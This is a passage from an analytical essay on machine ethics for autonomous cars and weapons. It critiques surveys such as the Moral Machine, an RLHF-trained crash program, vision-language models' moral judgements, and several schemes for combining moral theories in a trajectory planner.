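Better surveys could fix some of these faults, but they would still only show what people think. Nyholm doubts that such answers can serve as premises in a moral argument. As with the social dilemma surveys, people's views may change with experience, and respondents don't have to give reasons. Their answers can also be inconsistent, since nobody could defend the principle that everyone else's car should minimise harm while their own protects its passengers.

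John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, is harsher, comparing the Moral Machine to trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. According to Nyholm, he also thinks society should settle life-and-death matters through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons.

Paulo and colleagues develop the best reply, which is that governments can consult the public without obeying it. Majorities are sometimes wrong, but so are philosophers, whose judgements about imaginary cases also shift with the order and wording of the questions. In a democracy, laws may reflect what most people want as long as the laws respect everyone's basic rights. Governments also have a practical reason to consult the public, since people may refuse to use cars whose rules they dislike.

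This is a good defence of surveys as evidence for legislators, but a weaker one of Noothigattu and colleagues' system, which follows the average answer without anyone examining the reasons for it. Someone could remove objectionable preferences beforehand, but deciding which ones are objectionable requires a moral view that doesn't come from the answers. As The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* points out, the Moral Machine's designers rightly left out race and nationality. They kept social status and fitness, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether that was a mistake.

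Königs argues that people's intuitions about trolley cases probably don't respond to morally relevant differences. If so, collecting another million answers would let us measure those intuitions more precisely, but it wouldn't make them a better guide to right choices.

### Two raters and a crash program

In August 2026 Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, described a crash program trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that AI companies also use for chatbots. People compare pairs of actions, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. A second program then learns to choose actions that the reward model scores highly. If the scores of A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

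1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

A lead of 1 therefore means a 73% chance.

The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios, each described by 40 numbers such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each path. The car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied these moral theories, supplied the preferences. The researchers then tested the program on 40 scenarios, treating the manoeuvre that hit the fewest pedestrians as the correct "utilitarian" answer.

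The program gave that answer in 17 of 40 tests (42.5%). When the researchers removed the raters and rewarded the program directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They say the difference arose because the raters favoured self-sacrifice, or doing nothing, over actively redirecting harm. In their view, the program learned how people practise ethics rather than how philosophers define it.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would have scored 50%, yet the trained program never swerved left. It did swerve right, although a reluctance to redirect harm should have discouraged both swerves equally. The answer key also ignores passengers, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians should have scored well. Mbrice and colleagues' training curves suggest instead that the reward model had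 fitted noise in the raters' choices.

The "Kantian" version was even easier. Its correct answer was always to stay on course, so a program could get full marks while ignoring all 40 numbers. Mbrice and colleagues accept this and use the result only to check that their training software worked. A separate Kantian penalty, which they left off by default, applied only to swerves that hit a pedestrian. With it on, the car could swerve into an empty lane without this penalty, although that is a wrong answer under the answer key.

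Even if the raters did favour self-sacrifice, they were only two people, and Mbrice and colleagues don't claim that others would agree. The experiment is more useful for showing the method's pitfalls. A reward model can learn the quirks of a small group or a small dataset, and engineers can't tell which from the car's accuracy score. The researchers also trained the program on one standard and scored it by another. Engineers who want a car to minimise casualties can reward that directly, without raters. If they want it to follow people's judgement, they should test whether it predicts the choices of raters it hasn't learned from.

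### What nine countries think about military AI

Surveys about weapons have mostly informed policy debates, not the training of machines. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), with 1,000 each from China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The survey measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy by asking how far people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable.

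The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Principled opposition was almost unrelated to support for military AI in general. It was linked to lower support for the autonomous lethal system, but this link was only about a quarter as strong as the one between support and believing that AI benefits society. People who were more willing to use military force supported military AI more. Surprisingly, so did people who saw greater risks in AI, perhaps because they feared falling behind an enemy that used it.

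These results suggest that many people distinguish between using AI in war and letting it kill unsupervised, as deontological critics of autonomous weapons do. They don't show that people share the critics' reasons, because a utilitarian who expects such weapons to kill many civilians could also find using them morally unacceptable. Researchers could separate these reasons by asking people whether they would still object to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, but Jungherr and colleagues didn't vary the weapon's performance. They also note that their lethal example was defensive, and that an offensive weapon would probably have met more principled opposition.

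The sample included nobody from Ukraine or other active war zones, where people are most exposed to such weapons.

### Machines that judge by sight

Most research on teaching morality to AI models uses written dilemmas, whereas a car or a weapon has to respond to what its sensors detect. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the moral judgements of AI models that accept both text and pictures carry over from one to the other.

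Six models received the same dilemmas in three forms. In the first, the model read a short description. In the second, it wrote a detailed caption for a picture of the scene and decided from that caption. In the third, it decided directly from the picture, which also contained the written dilemma. The models could read that text accurately, so poor reading doesn't explain the results.

One test varied how many people an act would save and how many it would kill. When given the scenarios as text, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time if this meant killing ten people to save one, and about 60% of the time if it meant killing one to save ten. When given them as pictures, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. Another model, LLaVA, went from almost never acting to almost always acting.

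Constraints also weakened when pictures replaced text. With text, the odds that LLaMA would act were about a third lower if the act used someone's death as a means to save others, but this difference disappeared with pictures. LLaVA became more likely to act when it stood to benefit.

When the dilemmas were shown as pictures and the potential victims differed in only one personal trait, the models' preferences for the young over the old, or for civilians over criminals, nearly vanished. This apparent sign of the impartiality the German commission wanted did not hold for one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, when several traits and the number of victims varied together. The characters' traits then accounted for 95% of what drove its decisions, up from 58% with captions, and the number of lives accounted for less than 5%.

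A larger Qwen model was more consistent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was less affected in several tests. All six models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and the pictures looked like scenes from a simple video game. The figures may therefore not apply to a current model given images of a real street. Still, engineers who build a car around such a model can't assume that it will act on camera images the same way it answers written questions.

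They could have separate software count the people in each path and pass the numbers on as text, since most models took numbers into account about as well with captions as with short descriptions. This would only partly solve the problem, because captions alone made some models more likely to choose to use people as means.

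## Does combining the theories work better?

Engineers can't determine which moral considerations ought to count by collecting millions of answers, and each theory alone leaves gaps. Some researchers have therefore built designs that draw on several theories.

Engineers can combine the theories by ranking them or by adding up the scores each theory gives an action. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, describes both methods. A system that ranks the theories might follow its duties and calculate consequences only when two duties conflict. Its designers have to specify when the second theory takes over, and that theory may then recommend something the first forbids. A system that adds up scores always reaches an answer, but somebody has to decide how much each theory's score counts.

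### A planner with five principles

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich used both methods in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner generates candidate paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age and sex. Mass matters a great deal. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, her speed changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by about 3.

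The planner then sorts the paths into classes. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk goes into a lower class, and the planner uses it only if no better class contains a path. Within the best available class, it picks the path with the lowest cost. In normal driving the cost includes comfort and travel time, but once no acceptable path is left, only risk counts. The cost of risk is

w₁(B − R) + w₂E + w₃M,

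where the w's are weights and

- B is the average risk to everyone involved, which is the utilitarian part;
- R is a discount on the risk to people who are responsible for the danger;
- E is the average difference in risk between any two people;
- M is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.

Harm to people who break traffic rules counts for less, as does harm to a driver who runs into the car in front. Harm to anyone in a motor vehicle counts for slightly less, because motor vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

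Suppose the planner faces the crash scene with the pedestrian, and all the weights are equal. Every manoeuvre could kill somebody, so M is the same for all three and doesn't affect the choice. Without any discount for responsibility, the rest of the cost is:

| Manoeuvre | Average risk (B) | Average difference (E) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.0775 | 0.1517 | 0.2292 |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | 0.0450 | 0.0633 | 0.1083 |
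| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.0375 | 0.0617 | 0.0992 |

The car mounts the pavement, as a purely utilitarian car would. It does so even if it discounts nearly all of the risk to the pedestrian because she stepped out. But if it discounts the risk to people in vehicles by more than about 23%, it swerves into the oncoming lane. The cap on risk has no effect here, because any cap low enough for ordinary driving would rule out all three manoeuvres. The cap therefore protects people much less than a deontological constraint, which is supposed to hold even in an emergency.

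Equal weights can also produce a result that nobody would want. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 4 in a million and a pedestrian no risk, and another gives both of them 4 in a million. The average risk is 2 in a million on the first path and 4 on the second, and the difference between the two people's risks is 4 on the first and 0 on the second. Adding the average and the difference gives 6 for the first path and 4 for the second, so the car takes the second path and endangers the pedestrian without making the cyclist safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Engineers could avoid the problem by first discarding any path that is worse for somebody and better for nobody than another available path.

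Geisslinger and colleagues ran the mixed planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers wrote others to be dangerous. They compared the mixed planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the mixed planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. The simulated collisions did about as much harm to other road users under the mixed planner as under the selfish one, but there were too few collisions for this comparison to be very informative.

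The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out. More importantly, they didn't test a planner that only minimised average risk, so their results don't show that five principles work better than one. The results do suggest that a car should take other people's risks into account, but every theory in this debate already recommends that.

Later researchers have worked on other parts of the problem. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the Munich planner and improves the network that predicts where other road users will go. Better predictions would help any planner, whatever its weights. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on the literature on meaningful human control and judges paths by how well they fit people's reasons.

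### Protecting whoever is worst placed

The idea behind M comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would occupy in it. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Derek Leben based his 2017 crash algorithm on this rule, called maximin. In the crash scene, his car enters the oncoming lane because the highest risk to any one person is then 0.10, compared with 0.12 if it mounts the pavement and 0.30 if it brakes.

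Geoff Keeling objected that this rule gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-placed person. Suppose a pedestrian has a 0.90 risk of dying if the car brakes and 0.89 if it swerves into a wall, but swerving also gives the passenger a 0.80 risk. Leben's rule makes the car swerve, which in a thousand such crashes saves 10 pedestrians and kills 800 passengers. As in the case of the pedestrian and the three passers-by, someone who didn't know which person she would be would have no reason to choose Leben's rule. Rawls thought caution made sense partly because people choosing the basic rules of a society wouldn't know the odds, whereas a crash algorithm works from estimates of them.

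In the Munich planner, maximin is only one term in a sum, so other considerations can outweigh it. But this term, M, measures the worst possible harm and not its probability. Suppose one path has a 2 in a million chance of hitting a cyclist with a harm of 0.30, and another has a 1 in a million chance with a harm of 0.31. The average risks differ by less than one in a million, while M differs by 0.01. With equal weights, the car takes the path that is twice as likely to hit the cyclist. Because M ignores probability, Geisslinger and colleagues shrink it by raising it to a power. If the power is 10, the difference in M falls to about 2 in a million. The choice of power matters far more than the supposedly equal weights.

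### Scoring the driver, the act and the outcome

The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model is based on how people judge each other. According to *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, 2020), people react positively or negatively to someone's character, to what they did and to how it turned out, then combine these reactions into one judgement. The three parts correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and utilitarianism respectively. Under this model, breaking a rule can be acceptable overall if the person meant well and the result was good.

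A car has no character, so *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (Cecchini and Dubljević) replaces the three parts with driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each part a score from 0 to 1 and a weight.

They also carried out the first test of the model in traffic, with 274 people who had at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is late taking a child to school. The parent stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red one, and either arrives on time or has a minor collision. Participants rated how acceptable the parent's conduct was from 1 to 10. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, repeated the test with 457 professional ethicists, about half of whom watched videos instead of reading. They also showed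 five kinds of traffic story to 146 students on a 360-degree screen. This is how much each factor raised the average rating:

| Participants | Good rather than bad driver | Keeping rather than breaking the rule | No collision rather than a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Ethicists, text | 1.1 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Ethicists, video | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Students, 360-degree video | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

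The driver's character mattered in every group. Participants' preferred moral theory made no significant difference to how much each factor counted. This gives some reason to hope that people with different theories can agree on how cars should drive.

Getting weights from these numbers is much harder. Following the rule mattered most to the philosophers, but the ethicists who read nearly the same stories preferred drivers who broke it. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for this, though they suggest that readers may have seen the violations as mere breaches of convention. The videos opened with striking scenes of cruelty, which may have made character seem more important than it would on a real road. All the participants were also judging human drivers, not self-driving cars.

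The choice of weights would change what a car does. Suppose a self-driving car is taking an injured passenger to hospital and meets a red light at an empty junction. Suppose also that crossing scores 0.9 for the agent, 0.1 for the deed and 0.8 for the consequences, while waiting scores 0.5, 1.0 and 0.6. Crossing scores higher overall (0.74 to 0.61) if the weights are proportional to the students' ratings, but waiting scores higher (0.75 to 0.52) if they are proportional to the philosophers' ratings.

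A weighted sum doesn't quite match people's judgements either. In the school story, obeying the light raised the philosophers' ratings by 1.8 points when the parent was abusive and by 3.2 when the parent was caring. No fixed weight for obeying the light can reproduce both results. Pflanzer and colleagues also point out that participants knew how each journey ended, whereas a car has to choose before the outcome is known. People may judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk.

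Dubljević argues that the model would help in an attack like the one in Nice in 2016, when a man drove a lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people. If five attackers were in the lorry, a utilitarian car that had to hit either the lorry or one pedestrian would hit the pedestrian. Cars using the model would tag the lorry as an enemy, with technology that armed forces use to tell friend from foe. They would then not put the attackers' lives ahead of a pedestrian's, and empty cars could block the road.

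But a utilitarian would also count the people the lorry was about to kill, and would block the road to save them. A lorry with failed brakes may also hit several people in a row, and cars that labelled its driver an enemy would make a terrible mistake. Deciding who is hostile is a task for weapons, so the proposal to give it to family cars is surprising.

Dubljević replies to the objection that the model only describes how people judge. He thinks we should presume the model is sound until critics show otherwise, because it reflects the intuitions behind all three theories. But the burden of proof should be on the model's supporters, because the ratings show only that people dislike a driver who is cruel to his child, not that his cruelty should affect whether he may go through a yellow light. NC State (2025) reports that Daniel Shussett and Dubljević have made the model precise in a different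 way, by expressing it in deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission. This makes the model easier to program, but it doesn't provide the weights.

### Where do the weights come from?

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) think the model's three parts are too vague for a car to use. They propose "augmented utilitarianism", in which a car adds up weighted scores for specific attributes such as physical harm, legality, the pedestrian's moral responsibility and damage to the car. They asked 100 people aged 18 to 34 to rate how relevant each of 11 attributes was in a set of traffic scenarios. The participants suggested two more, environmental harm and energy efficiency.

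The relevance of physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car differed significantly between life-and-death scenarios and ordinary ones. Gros and colleagues conclude that a car may need to change the weights it gives these factors as a situation becomes more dangerous. It would then need a rule for when to change them, and near the point of change a small error in estimating the danger could abruptly alter the car's behaviour.

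Relevance ratings also can't serve as weights, because somebody may rate both physical harm and legality 5 out of 5 and still think a broken leg is far worse than crossing a solid line. To get weights, researchers would have to ask how much lawbreaking people would accept to avoid a given amount of harm. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the weights, perhaps with different settings for different countries or even individuals. But weights chosen by vote or survey wouldn't come from any of the theories the planner combines.

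Combining the theories in a weighted sum also loses some of their reasons. A deontologist thinks a pedestrian's right not to be endangered limits what a car may do to save its passengers time. In the sum, her risk only counts against an action, and enough saved time can outweigh it. A virtue ethicist wants drivers to be considerate out of care for other people, while the Agent-Deed-Consequence model gives a car points for braking gently. Giving weight to equality departs from utilitarianism, because the car will sometimes accept more deaths as a result. Each theorist could still support the design as a compromise, but none could say that it follows their theory.

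### Acting on several theories without knowing which is right

An engineer may believe that one moral theory is right but be unsure which. Some philosophers think she should treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. She would multiply each theory's score for an act by her confidence in the theory, add up the results and pick the act with the highest total. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied this idea to self-driving cars in 2017.

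Suppose she is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a deontological theory that objects only to shifting risk onto uninvolved people. In 100 crashes like the one with the pedestrian, the utilitarian cost is 31 deaths if the car brakes, 18 if it enters the oncoming lane and 15 if it mounts the pavement. Of those deaths, 0, 8 and 12 are among uninvolved people. She still has to decide how bad each of these 8 or 12 deaths is, according to the deontologist, on the utilitarian's scale. If each counts as k points, the total cost of each manoeuvre is:

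| k | Brake | Oncoming lane | Pavement | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 13.8 | Pavement |
| 2 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 18.6 | Oncoming lane |
| 3 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 23.4 | Brake |

Her confidence in the theories is the same in every row, yet the car does something different each time. She can't get the value of k from either theory. If she makes the duty absolute, k is infinite and the car always brakes, even if she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the duty exists.

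One common solution is to put the theories on the same scale by giving each theory's best option 1 point and its worst 0. Braking then scores 0.40, the oncoming lane 0.62 and the pavement 0.60, so the car enters the oncoming lane. The result changes if there is a fourth option, driving on without braking, which gives the pedestrian a 0.95 risk of death. Nobody would choose it, but it is so bad for a utilitarian that the other three options move closer together on the utilitarian scale. Braking now scores 0.88 and the oncoming lane 0.71, so the car brakes. A planner that compares dozens of paths would have this problem constantly, because its choice would depend on which bad paths it happened to generate.

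The engineer could avoid comparing scales by following the theory she is most confident in. The car would then mount the pavement whether she was 51% or 99% confident in utilitarianism. It is also unclear why her confidence should matter to the bystander, who may be sure that the car has no right to hit him.

### Giving each theory its own job

Radiation protection offers a way to use several principles without adding them up. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's suggestion that the three principles of radiation protection correspond to the three main moral theories. Justification, which Hansson links to virtue, requires a good reason for exposing anyone to radiation. Optimisation, the utilitarian principle, requires keeping the total exposure as low as is reasonable. Individual dose limits are the deontological principle. The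 international limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year from planned activities, however much other people would benefit from her receiving more.

Justification is only loosely linked to virtue, since regulators usually ask whether a practice does more good than harm, which sounds utilitarian. Giving each theory a separate role is still useful. A city could first ask whether it has good reason to allow robotaxis, then limit the yearly risk that the fleet adds for any one person. The company would reduce total harm as far as it could within that limit.

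Suppose one set of routes would lead to 8 deaths a year but expose each resident of one street to a risk of 60 in a million. Another set would lead to 9 deaths a year, but nobody's risk would exceed 20 in a million. If the city's limit is 20 in a million, the company has to use the second set. The city doesn't have to decide how to trade fairness against deaths for every manoeuvre, but by choosing that limit it has in effect accepted one more death a year.

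The comparison also suggests that the limit should protect pedestrians rather than passengers. Dose limits don't apply to patients having medical scans or radiotherapy, because the patients themselves benefit and have normally agreed to the treatment. Passengers are in a similar position, while pedestrians are more like people who live near a nuclear plant. But no one can measure a pedestrian's risk the way a badge records a nuclear worker's dose, so the company would have to estimate it street by street from near misses and rare collisions.

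Radiation authorities use different rules in an accident, when it may be impossible to keep everyone below the normal limits. It may also be impossible to keep everyone's risk within normal limits in a car crash, so Hansson's model is better suited to deciding where and how a fleet operates than to deciding whether a car should swerve onto the pavement or into the oncoming lane.

### What carries over to weapons?

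Designs that share out risk make little sense for a weapon that is meant to kill people. Most road users have an equal claim to safety, so it is reasonable to weigh their risks on one scale. An attack, however, is intended to put the enemy soldier at high risk of death. A planner designed to equalise risk could narrow the large gap between the soldier and nearby civilians by endangering the civilians. A weapon following a maximin rule would protect its own target, as the person at greatest risk. If the designers instead give enemy soldiers no weight, the calculation includes no reason to spare them when they surrender.

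Hansson's division of labour carries over better to autonomous weapons, as long as a human commander has to justify the attack. Fixed rules would forbid aiming at civilians or at soldiers who had surrendered. The weapon could then choose the lawful method with the lowest expected harm to civilians, as Arkin's ethical governor does. But someone still has to compare civilian deaths with military advantage to judge proportionality, and radiation protection has no equivalent of an advantage gained by killing people.

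The US Army has paid for research on comparing actions on a single scale. Goodall describes a model called the Metric of Evil, which compares two possible battlefield actions by adding up the evil of each one's consequences. It takes into account whether the harm is intended and how uncertain the estimates are. A panel of experts rates some test cases, and the developers adjust the weights until the model's answers match the panel's. The developers wanted the model to help commanders at first and eventually to be used in robots.

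Including intention improves on counting deaths alone, but it turns the ban on intentionally killing civilians into a large penalty that a valuable enough target could outweigh. The model also produces a score without reasons, so a commander who saw that a strike scored well couldn't tell whether few civilians were at risk or the panel had given civilian lives little weight.
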